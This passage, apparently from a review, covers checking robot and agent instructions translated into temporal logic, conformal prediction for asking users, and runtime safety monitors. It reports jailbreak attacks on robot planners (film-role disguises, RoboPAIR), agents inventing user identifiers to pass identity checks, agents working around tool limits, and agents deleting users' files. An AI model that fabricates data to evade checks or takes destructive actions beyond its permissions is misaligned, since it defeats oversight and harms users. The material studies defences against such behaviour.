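This formula doesn't specify an order, so a robot could serve the tea before heating the water. The critic takes the propositions from the formula and uses common sense to judge each step of the plan alongside the neighbouring steps. It may put the steps in a sensible order, but it doesn't check the formula. With Claude as the critic, ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, while missing actions stayed at about ten. Without the formula, ordering errors were 9.8 per plan, so the formula contributed little. These counts are based on a reference plan, so sensible alternatives also count as errors.

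Neither system shows that a critic can reliably judge a formula, and the small audit by Rosa and colleagues described earlier found a critic that could not.

### How a shared misunderstanding passes all three

Suppose every available model associates the word "until" with the LTL operator of the same name. A user tells a robot not to enter until the alarm is off, meaning only that it should keep out while the alarm rings.

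1. The translator makes five attempts and writes A each time, so the agreement is perfect.
2. Another model translates A back as "stay outside until the alarm is off", which matches the instruction.
3. A critic reads the instruction and the formula, makes the same association and approves.

The robot then goes to the control panel and silences the alarm. Three checks have passed, but all relied on the same association, so together they provide hardly more evidence than one. An equivalence test would not have helped either, because all five formulas were the same. A program that replaced "until" with "weak until" and showed the user the difference would have helped.

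Clark and Katz reduce this risk with a checker that uses no language model when it runs. A large, hand-written grammar of English produces the readings it permits for a sentence, and fixed rules convert those readings into logic. For example, "every student read a book" has one reading in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings. If the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot handle the sentence, the checker returns no verdict.

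The checker's verdicts were right at least 99.7% of the time on translations that three small models wrote for four benchmarks, but it often gives no verdict. When the researchers answered a question only if the checker had approved every sentence in it, all the answers were correct, but they could answer only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions on three benchmarks. The checker would probably give no verdict even more often on everyday commands to a robot, because the benchmark sentences were fairly regular and the researchers prepared conversion rules for each benchmark.

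Even checking a translation against an independent grammar can't establish which reading the speaker meant. On LongFaithCheck, the checker approved ten formulas that differed from the reference. Five of them translated sentences of the form "some box is not fragile" as "no box is fragile". The grammar permits that reading, but few people would mean it, and a robot that relied on it might handle every box roughly.

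### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced the general release of Automated Reasoning checks in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The service uses logic to test an AI assistant's answers against a company's written policies. It can also check the output of agents, and AWS describes a use in which it checks response plans for power cuts.

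The service first translates a policy document, such as a bank's rules for approving mortgages, into logical rules and variables. Later, whenever the assistant answers a question, the service translates the question and answer into logic. It then reports whether the answer is valid, invalid or dependent on further assumptions.

The customer is responsible for reviewing the rules. AWS recommends that customers who aren't experts in logic start with scenarios that the service generates from the rules. The customer marks each one as possible or impossible, then writes further tests with expected results. Someone who understands mortgages can therefore find mistakes without reading formulas. But because the scenarios come from the rules, they may not cover a clause that the translation left out.

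Nobody reviews the translation of each answer in the same way. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, each translation comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the customer can set a minimum. The minimum helps only if wrong translations tend to score lower than correct ones.

Later additions automate more of the review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes how the service generates test questions and answers from the same policy document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a feature that works out how to change a policy so that it passes the customer's tests. Both features save work, but they make the tests more important. If the service misreads a clause the same way when it writes the rules and the tests, the tests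 will pass. And if a test has the wrong expected answer, refinement may change a correct rule to fit it.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Its announcement gives no test set or definition for this figure, and "up to" suggests a best case. The figure most likely describes how often the service correctly judges an answer against a policy. If so, it doesn't measure how often the generated rules match what the policy's writers meant.

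### Where proof stops

Mathematical proof can establish that a plan satisfies a formula, that two formulas are equivalent, or that no plan exists. It can't establish that a formula matches what a person intended, because proof relates formal objects to each other and an intention isn't one. Writing the intention down as another formula raises the same question about that formula. Quansah and Bonnah accept this limit and treat a formula that has passed their automatic checks as a proposal that a person may still need to review.

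Deciding whether a formula matches the intention therefore requires evidence or someone's judgement. Checking every possible behaviour is impractical even for small formulas. With two propositions there are four situations at each step, so 4⁵ = 1,024 behaviours are five steps long. With five propositions there are 32⁵, or about 34 million.

Equivalence tests reduce the number of behaviours a person has to judge by selecting the few that distinguish the candidate formulas. For the alarm instruction, two questions are enough to choose between A, B and C: one about an alarm that never stops, and one about an alarm that starts again. But the user may also have expected the robot to go in once the alarm was off. None of the three formulas requires that, so a robot could stay outside all day and still satisfy whichever one the user chose.

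## Measuring uncertainty and asking the user

A translator that never asks the user will sometimes act on the wrong reading of an instruction, but it is useless if it asks about everything. *Conformal prediction* uses the model's record on past instructions to choose the threshold for asking. A fixed threshold, such as asking unless eight out of ten sampled translations agree, doesn't show how often the translation they agree on is wrong.

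### How conformal prediction works

1. Collect calibration examples, which are instructions whose correct translations people already know.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the model did. If 3 of its 10 samples were correct, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n examples and an error allowance α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
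4. For a new instruction, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 19 examples and a 10% allowance, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose this score is 0.7. The translator must choose the next symbol of a formula, and ten samples give three different answers.

| Answer | Samples | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| until | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
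| and | 4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| eventually | 1 | 0.9 | No |

Two answers remain, so the system asks. A majority vote would have gone ahead with "until".

The 90% rate follows from symmetry. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 19 examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the kept set contains the correct answer at least 18/20 = 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gives the correct answers in the calibration examples high scores, which raises the cut-off and leads to larger sets and more questions.

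Stricter targets need more examples. A 1% allowance needs at least 99. With only 19, the system would need the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so it would have to keep every possible answer.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. If no two scores are equal, about one in twelve sets of 19 scores would produce a true rate below 80%, and nobody would know whether theirs was one of them.

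### KnowNo and plans for robots

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Its system, KnowNo, provided one of the two rules for when to ask in the kitchen tests described earlier. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model writes four possible next actions, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then given the five options as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

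To guard against an unrepresentative calibration set, the researchers used 400 examples and tightened the cut-off until they had a 99% chance of achieving the target rate with that set.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had seen. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In another test, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still reached its 85% target with this model, but asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with a better model.

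### Building a formula one symbol at a time

ConformalNL2LTL, the system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, applies the idea to temporal logic. It builds the formula from left to right, with GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek v3 as the second.

1. GPT-4o receives the instruction, the robot's skills and the formula so far, and suggests the next symbol ten times.
2. A program deletes invalid suggestions, merges propositions with nearly the same meaning and counts the rest.
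3. The system keeps every symbol that passes the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it adds that symbol to the formula.
4. If several remain, DeepSeek goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the symbols in both sets.
5. If one symbol is left, the system adds it. If several are left, the user chooses.
6. If no symbol is left, or the user sees that the right one is missing, the translation halts.

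The process repeats until the models produce a symbol that marks the end.

In the researchers' example for the red-box instruction, five samples of the first proposition include `p_red_box` twice and `p_red_package`, `p_green_bottle` and an invalid answer once each. The program deletes the invalid answer and merges "package" into "box", so the red box gets three of the four remaining votes. In a warehouse with both a red box and a red package, this merging could hide a real difference.

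If each symbol had a separate 99% guarantee, a formula of ten symbols could still be wrong up to 10% of the time. The steps also depend on each other, which breaks the symmetry the method relies on. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat a whole instruction as one calibration example and score it by its worst step. The score is 1 minus the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step. If the correct symbols had frequencies of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9 in one model and 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other, the score is 0.6. When a new instruction's worst step passes the cut-off, all its other steps pass too, so the chosen rate applies to the complete formula.

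The researchers tested three targets. For each, they ran ten rounds with 200 calibration instructions and 20 test instructions.

| Target | Correct, two models | Formulas needing the user, two models | Correct, GPT-4o only | Formulas needing the user, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

At the 99% target, the user chose 0.378% of the symbols. This understates how intrusive the system is, because one formula has many symbols and a single question interrupts the whole task. At the 4% rate in the table, a robot given 50 instructions a day would interrupt its user twice, compared with about 18 times without the second model. The success rates are close to the targets, and with about 200 tests per row, small differences could be due to chance.

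At the 95% target, the user never had to help. The same method without a cut-off or help scored 87.4% on a separate sample, so most of the improvement probably came from the second model. But when GPT-4o's set contains only one symbol and that symbol is wrong, the system adds it without asking anyone.

### Withholding a finished formula

The success rate in ConformalNL2LTL counts a halt and a wrong formula as the same kind of failure, although a robot that stops is usually safer than one that does the wrong thing. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits only the wrong formulas that reach the robot. It works with any translator and either accepts or withholds the translator's finished formula.

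It bases the decision on two checks that are weak evidence alone, as the previous section explained. The first translates the formula back into English, and another model compares the result with the instruction. The second translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas have the same meaning. The two results are averaged into a suspicion score.

Calibration then shows how much suspicion to tolerate. The researchers set a risk budget, which is the largest acceptable share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong formula. If k wrong formulas in a calibration set of n fall below the threshold, the rule requires

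(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 19 examples and a 10% budget, k can be at most 1. The system can therefore sort the 19 formulas from least to most suspicious and accept every formula before the second wrong one.

The table gives results for GPT-5.2 with a 10% budget. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with time limits such as "within 12 to 50 seconds". The standard cut-off comes from applying ordinary conformal prediction to the same suspicion scores.

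| Test set | Wrong if everything is accepted | Accepted and wrong, standard cut-off | Accepted and wrong, risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL, simple | 42% | 33% | 7% |
| STL, medium | 43% | 33% | 10% |
| STL, complex | 55% | 37% | 9% |
| LTL, simple | 65% | 57% | 0% (all withheld) |
| LTL, medium | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| LTL, complex | 50% | 27% | 10% |

The standard cut-off does badly because it is designed to keep the right answer in a set, which means keeping most answers. That is harmless when a person chooses from the set, but here the robot carries out whatever the system keeps. No threshold could meet the budget on the simple LTL instructions, so the system withheld everything.

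The high error rates are partly the benchmark's fault, since it contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas.

The 10% error budget is a share of all instructions, including those the system doesn't accept. With all the STL instructions calibrated together, the system accepted 34.7% of them, so as many as 29% of the formulas the robot would act on could be wrong without exceeding the budget. To judge how far to trust an accepted formula, a user needs to know both the error budget and the acceptance rate.

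The two checks catch different mistakes. Of the STL translations that came out the same every time, 37.5% were still wrong, and repeating the translation cannot detect those errors. Some of these formulas attach a time limit to the wrong part of the sentence, and the English version can make that mistake visible. But the combined score is far from reliable. Given one wrong and one correct STL translation, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

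### Whose instructions the guarantee covers

Both systems guarantee an average success rate across instructions like those in the calibration set. If one instruction in a hundred tells a robot to do something dangerous, the translator could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 99% target. It could also get every instruction from a resident with unusual phrasing wrong, if those instructions were equally rare.

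One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as Wang, Luo and colleagues do for their levels of difficulty. But a 99% target requires at least 99 examples per group. For a command that makes up 1% of instructions, developers would have to collect about 9,900 instructions from ordinary use to get that many. They could write the examples themselves, but the guarantee would then cover the commands they imagined, which may differ from what people say. There are also no examples yet for a new user.

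A method that guarantees a success rate can still ask the user unnecessary questions. In the kitchen tests, Llama-3-8B with KnowNo asked about clear instructions as often as about ambiguous ones.

The person who supplies the calibration answers also decides what counts as correct. In one of Sundarsingh and colleagues' instructions, the robot must stay out of region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. "While" could mean that the delivery happens at any time or only after the robot reaches street 4. They chose the first reading, so the second counts as a mistake in their system. They acknowledge that translation could get worse if the eventual user reads such sentences differently.

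### Whether people answer correctly

The guarantees for KnowNo and ConformalNL2LTL assume that the user picks the right answer whenever it is among the options. KnowNo turns its options into an ordinary question, but ConformalNL2LTL asks the user to choose the next symbol in an incomplete formula. This is difficult for people with no training in logic, who are the people such translators are meant to help.

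This assumption matters less when a system asks fewer questions. If users chose wrongly for a quarter of the formulas that need their help, success at the 99% target would fall by one percentage point for the two-model version and by about nine for the version with only GPT-4o.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

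People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were more likely to accept a faulty response if the mistake was in a part of the task they had been asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). They also approved more of the correct responses, so part of the effect was a general willingness to accept.

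This was an experiment with a chat assistant and planted mistakes, so the numbers may not apply to robots. But the same thing could easily happen when a robot asks which mug to fetch. The person might say "the blue one", feel understood, and not notice that the robot plans to take it to the wrong desk.

### When the instructions change

Sundarsingh and colleagues also calibrated their system on delivery tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring.

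| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing the user, familiar | Formulas needing the user, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 4% | 6% |

At the 99% target, failures rose from under 1% to 15.5%, while the share of formulas that required asking the user rose only from 4% to 6%. An operator who monitored only the number of questions would hardly notice that the guarantee had failed.

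Some changes do less damage. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) calibrated a planner on keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on a smaller map with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With a 95% target, it completed 98.1% of 80 missions correctly, including those where it asked for help. The rate may have stayed above the target because the missions were of the same four types as before. New skills and new kinds of task seem more dangerous than new objects, but two studies are not enough to establish this.

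*Robust* conformal prediction makes the sets large enough to cover every source of data within a chosen distance of the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, used it to plan safe movements in simulations where the surroundings changed. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest it for translation but have not tried it. Someone would still have to decide how large a change to allow for, and larger sets would mean more questions for the user.

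Wang, Luo and colleagues instead try to detect unfamiliar instructions before translating them. Their filter represents each instruction as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the nearest familiar ones. They tested the filter by calibrating on instructions of one difficulty level and translating those of another. Without the filter, four of the six combinations exceeded the 10% budget. The filter brought three of them below it, but the fourth stayed at 15.1% because the medium instructions did not look unusual compared with the complex ones used for calibration.

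Even with matching levels and the filter on, the rates for medium and complex instructions were 11.0% and 13.7%. The researchers kept each threshold fixed in this test, and a bound that holds on average over calibration sets can fail for a particular set.

### The price of more questions

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros measured how quickly the number of questions increases as the target rises. Before training, their small planning model was so unreliable that the system kept all six possible actions and asked at every step. They then trained it to give confident answers only when it was right. The table shows the results after training with a 95% target.

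| Target | Missions planned correctly, with help if needed | Missions completed without a question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from its lowest level to its highest increased success by two percentage points, but it also increased the share of missions with an interruption from 8% to 62%. The system exceeded its target every time, so it was asking the user more often than it needed to.

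People who are asked questions constantly start to ignore them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of software agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Both papers deal with requests for permission rather than questions about meaning, but a person who gets 18 questions a day from a robot may also start picking the first option.

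Letting the language model decide when to ask doesn't solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions to place a piece, some of which didn't make clear which piece the speaker meant. GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that the study could not show that it asked more often when the instruction was ambiguous.

Other researchers train a system to judge when a question is worthwhile. *PACT* (2026) compared several such methods for household-style robot assistance and found that a learned rule achieved strong accuracy while asking fewer questions than a model prompted to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has an agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal.

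Neither uncertainty nor a conformal cut-off takes account of how bad a mistake would be. If the user always answers correctly, a question is worth asking when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Under *CATWAY*'s penalties of 5 for a mistake and 1 for a question, the robot should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If the penalty for a mistake were 1,000, as when a command erases someone's only copy of their work, the robot should ask when the chance is above 0.1%. Ten samples are too few to measure a chance that small, because a model that goes wrong once in a thousand attempts will give ten identical correct answers about 99% of the time.

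## Limiting what the agent may do

Some translations will be wrong however carefully a system checks them and however often it asks the user. Another strategy is to block the dangerous actions that result. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules and blocks any that would break one. It doesn't rely on the user's request, so it still works when the request has been mistranslated, as long as the resulting action breaks a rule.

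### A monitor with one rule

Take the rule "never move while a person is within a metre", which in LTL is

G (near → ¬moving)

The monitor takes two propositions as input. Sensors determine whether *near* is true, and the proposed action determines whether *moving* is true. The monitor has two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken", and can never leave "rule broken" once it enters it. Before each action, it computes which state the action would lead to. Suppose a robot has just picked up the red box and has to take it to storage.

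| Person within a metre? | Proposed action | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Drive to storage | Blocks it and sends the planner the reason |
| Yes | Drive to storage by another route | Blocks it for the same reason |
| Yes | Wait | Allows it |
| No | Drive to storage | Allows it |

Every route involves moving, so replanning can only produce a wait. The rule even stops the robot from backing away from someone.

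The robot in the table was standing still. If the robot is already driving, a person can come within a metre of it during an action, and blocking the next action is too late. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly to a stop in 1 second, while a person walks toward it at 1.5 metres per second. In those 1.1 seconds, the robot covers 0.6 metres and the person covers 1.65 metres. To stop by the time they are a metre apart, the robot has to start reacting when they are 3.25 metres apart. The monitor therefore needs a prediction of how the robot and the person will move.

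Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, built a monitor that predicts five steps ahead. If the predicted motion breaks a rule and a person or vehicle is close, the monitor switches to the action that has the largest safety margin. On a simulated driving benchmark, this cut collisions from 14 to 4 and slightly raised the overall driving score. The system learns its minimum distances from recordings, and those of people steering robots along sidewalks gave a minimum of 0.48 metres, or 0.6 metres with fewer than three people around. A one-metre rule is stricter and might often stop a robot on a busy sidewalk.

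### The Safety Chip

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) built an early monitor for robots controlled by a language model. A person writes each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formula. A program then joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into one automaton. When the robot's model proposes an action that would break a rule, the system blocks it. GPT-4 then explains the violation, and the system adds the explanation to the prompt because the model would otherwise probably propose something similar again.

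In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. It first proposes going to the bathroom, then the living room, and the monitor blocks both. With explanations of why both were blocked in its prompt, it starts with the bedroom.

The researchers tested 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. Some rules concerned only the order of rooms, and others involved objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

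| System | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: no violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the model's prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Monitor, unchecked translations | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, expert-checked translations | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

They also gave a real Spot robot up to ten rules per task. With the monitor, the robot never broke a rule and completed 98% of its tasks. With the rules in the prompt instead, it followed all of them in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. These tests used GPT-4 from 2023, and current models would probably follow a list of rules much better.

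The 100% result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured violations against the same checked formulas that the monitor enforced, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The results with unchecked translations are more informative, since a mistranslated rule can allow actions it should forbid or block actions the task needs. With those translations, 16% of runs under the room rules included a violation even though the monitor was working, and the robot completed fewer tasks.

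### RoboGuard and rules for the current scene

The Safety Chip's rules name particular rooms and objects, so a new building needs new rules. RoboGuard, the system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

1. A separate copy of GPT-4o receives the rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and its current map. It never receives the user's request, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of the rules.
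2. It reasons step by step and writes formulas for the scene, such as G ¬goto(region_1) if region 1 is a construction area.
3. A program runs the proposed plan through an automaton built from these formulas.
4. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the system falls back on a safe alternative.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the alternative as keeping as much of the plan as safety allows, but the algorithm in their paper is cruder. It returns either the whole plan or only the safety formula, which a robot can often satisfy by standing still. Removing only the unsafe steps could also go wrong. If a plan is to pick up a box, cross a hazardous area and put the box down in storage, deleting the crossing leaves the box in the wrong place.

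The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into someone, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. They used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, including some from an automated attack called RoboPAIR.

| Type of request | Harmful plans carried out, no guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
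| Request disguised as a film role | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

With RoboGuard, harmless tasks such as inspecting a plant still worked every time. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none did with it.

The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for example when the protected model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The formulas also cover only what is on the map, so when the researchers told the robot to find and hit a person, RoboGuard had no formula forbidding this until the robot detected someone.

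All of these harmful requests were deliberate, so the results show little about accidental mistranslations. For example, a robot that delivers the blue box instead of the red one breaks none of the three rules.

### Rules about order in software

Many rules for software agents concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules on agents that act by calling tools, such as a shop's customer-service agent. One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer's email address, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

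Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is writing it. A logic solver tests whether the actions so far, plus the new call, could still be part of an acceptable run. If not, Agent-C goes back and makes the model choose a different tool or argument. Agent-C can't access all of a commercial model's token probabilities, so for these models it rejects the whole call and requests another. If repeated attempts fail, it records an error.

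The researchers used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with a simulated customer.

| Model and tasks | No violation, without Agent-C | No violation, with it | Completed within the rules, without Agent-C | Completed within the rules, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
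| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as another customer's order details. No agent with Agent-C complied, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it complied in 29% of the retail cases.

The record is perfect by design, because no call can run until it passes the check. On the airline tasks, both commercial models followed every rule but still failed more than half the time. The checks also raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without any guard to 480.

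### Estimating the chance of a future violation

Some dangers build up even though each action looks safe. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns on the stove to make dinner and then leaves to fetch a package. Under its rule, it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. By the time it breaks the rule, the pot may have boiled dry.

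ProbGuard groups situations into a small number of states and counts how often the agent moved between them in recorded runs. From these counts it estimates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. As an invented example, suppose that at each step a robot in the kitchen with the stove on stays there 50% of the time, leaves 20% of the time and switches the stove off 30% of the time, which ends the danger. A robot outside stays out 30% of the time, returns 60% of the time and exceeds the time limit 10% of the time. If k and u are the chances of eventual danger from inside and outside, then

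k = 0.5k + 0.2u

u = 0.3u + 0.6k + 0.1

which gives k ≈ 0.09 and u ≈ 0.22. The chance of staying safe is about 91% in the kitchen and 78% outside, so a monitor with a 90% threshold would step in as soon as the robot left.

The researchers tested a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the task or added a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
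|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 30% | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 90% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn | 90% | 14% | 48% |

With the strictest stopping rule, 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe event nor a finished task. Warnings kept the robot far more useful, but one run in seven was unsafe.

In simulated driving, a 30% threshold gave no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A 70% threshold gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but it raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the extra warning time is of little use. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, though they calculated that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would need at least 530.

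### What a monitor does not catch

A monitor's guarantee depends on whether the propositions it reads are true. If a camera misses a person behind a shelf, the monitor reads *near* as false and lets the robot drive. A software agent can also supply false information. Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found that agents invented user identifiers to get past a required identity check. The safety checks stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a check blocked an action, the agents recovered at most 21% of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks. Agent-C's rule is harder to bypass because it compares the customer's identity with the shop's own record of who placed the order.

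Model size alone doesn't explain why Agent-C's results were so much better than Sah's. Sah tested two fairly small models, but Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks that the even smaller Qwen3-8B completed within the rules from 11% to 42%. Agent-C steers the model to an acceptable call instead of simply refusing, which probably helps. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found in tests of tool-using agents that blocking can also prevent damage that would make the task impossible to finish.

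How much a monitor helps also depends on the planner. In *SAGE* (2026), a program blocked 206 robot actions whose preconditions were not met, across 38 tasks and four models. Blocking them clearly raised the share of successful steps only for the simplest planner, which attempted the most such actions.

Many wrong translations break no rule. Suppose a translator gets 4% of instructions wrong, and one in ten of those errors would violate a rule. Even with a monitor that caught every violation, the agent would carry out the wrong task on 3.6% of instructions. The monitor would probably stop the most harmful errors, but it would not stop the robot from delivering blue boxes by mistake.

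Blocking actions also cannot make an agent do something necessary. For example, the rule F stove_off requires the stove to be off at some point. The robot has not broken this rule at any given moment, because it could still switch the stove off later. A deadline makes the violation detectable, but only after the deadline has passed.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by checking the plan before the agent starts. One of its rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A verifier confirms that every successful path through the plan includes that step, and a monitor then checks each action as the agent works. When the monitor blocks something, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. With Claude Opus 4.6, this method raised the share of airline tasks completed within the rules from 52% to 88%, and of retail tasks from 46.5% to 90.4%. The share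 reached only 18.6% on long tasks with files and documents.

The monitor was still necessary. With checked plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22.

### When a language model writes the rules

*PolicyBank* (2026) points out that systems like these assume the rules are complete and correct, and enforce flawed rules just as strictly. A language model that translates the rules can make the same kinds of mistakes as when it translates instructions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, calls runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety and identifies the translation of requirements as the bottleneck. It assigns its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of its nine main findings.

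Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the shop's policy. The rules contained some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B did exactly as well with them as with the handwritten ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one written policy, which was probably much clearer than most spoken instructions.

Rules are also easier to review than instructions, because there are fewer of them and they last longer. The three benchmarks in He et al. needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model drafted them, and people checked and corrected each set in a few hours. A robot given 50 instructions a day receives 18,250 a year. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 41 rules takes about three and a half hours, while reviewing a year of instructions takes about 1,500 hours.

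Careful review still misses mistakes. He and colleagues corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones only when they audited their results, so the zero violations they report are for the final rules. Only part of RoboGuard can be reviewed in advance. Its designer can check the three general rules once, but the protected model writes new formulas as the map changes, and nobody reviews those before the robot acts.

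### Permissions, reversible actions and approval

A permission limit removes an ability. If a coding agent's account cannot delete branches on the shared server, misreading "clean up old branches" does no harm there. The limit doesn't depend on a camera or a model's judgement, but it also blocks the deletion when the user wants it. Systems such as Progent, which *PolicyBank* describes as a language for controlling an agent's privileges tool by tool, allow finer limits.

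None of the experiments above measured the effect of permissions separately. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, agents often carried on without the tools they needed, which is indirect evidence that agents may look for a way around a limit. So forbidding a delete tool is not enough if the agent can still run a delete command another way.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes that nothing blocks. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of erasing them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. In the earlier example, a translator that made two errors a day caused permanent damage about once every 50 days. If people could undo nine in ten of those cases, permanent damage would occur about once every 500 days. The evidence comes from accidents, such as the mass deletion described earlier, rather than experiments. A remote backup could have made that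 deletion reversible. Someone also has to notice the mistake before the backup expires, and backups can't undo physical damage, such as a robot breaking a vase.

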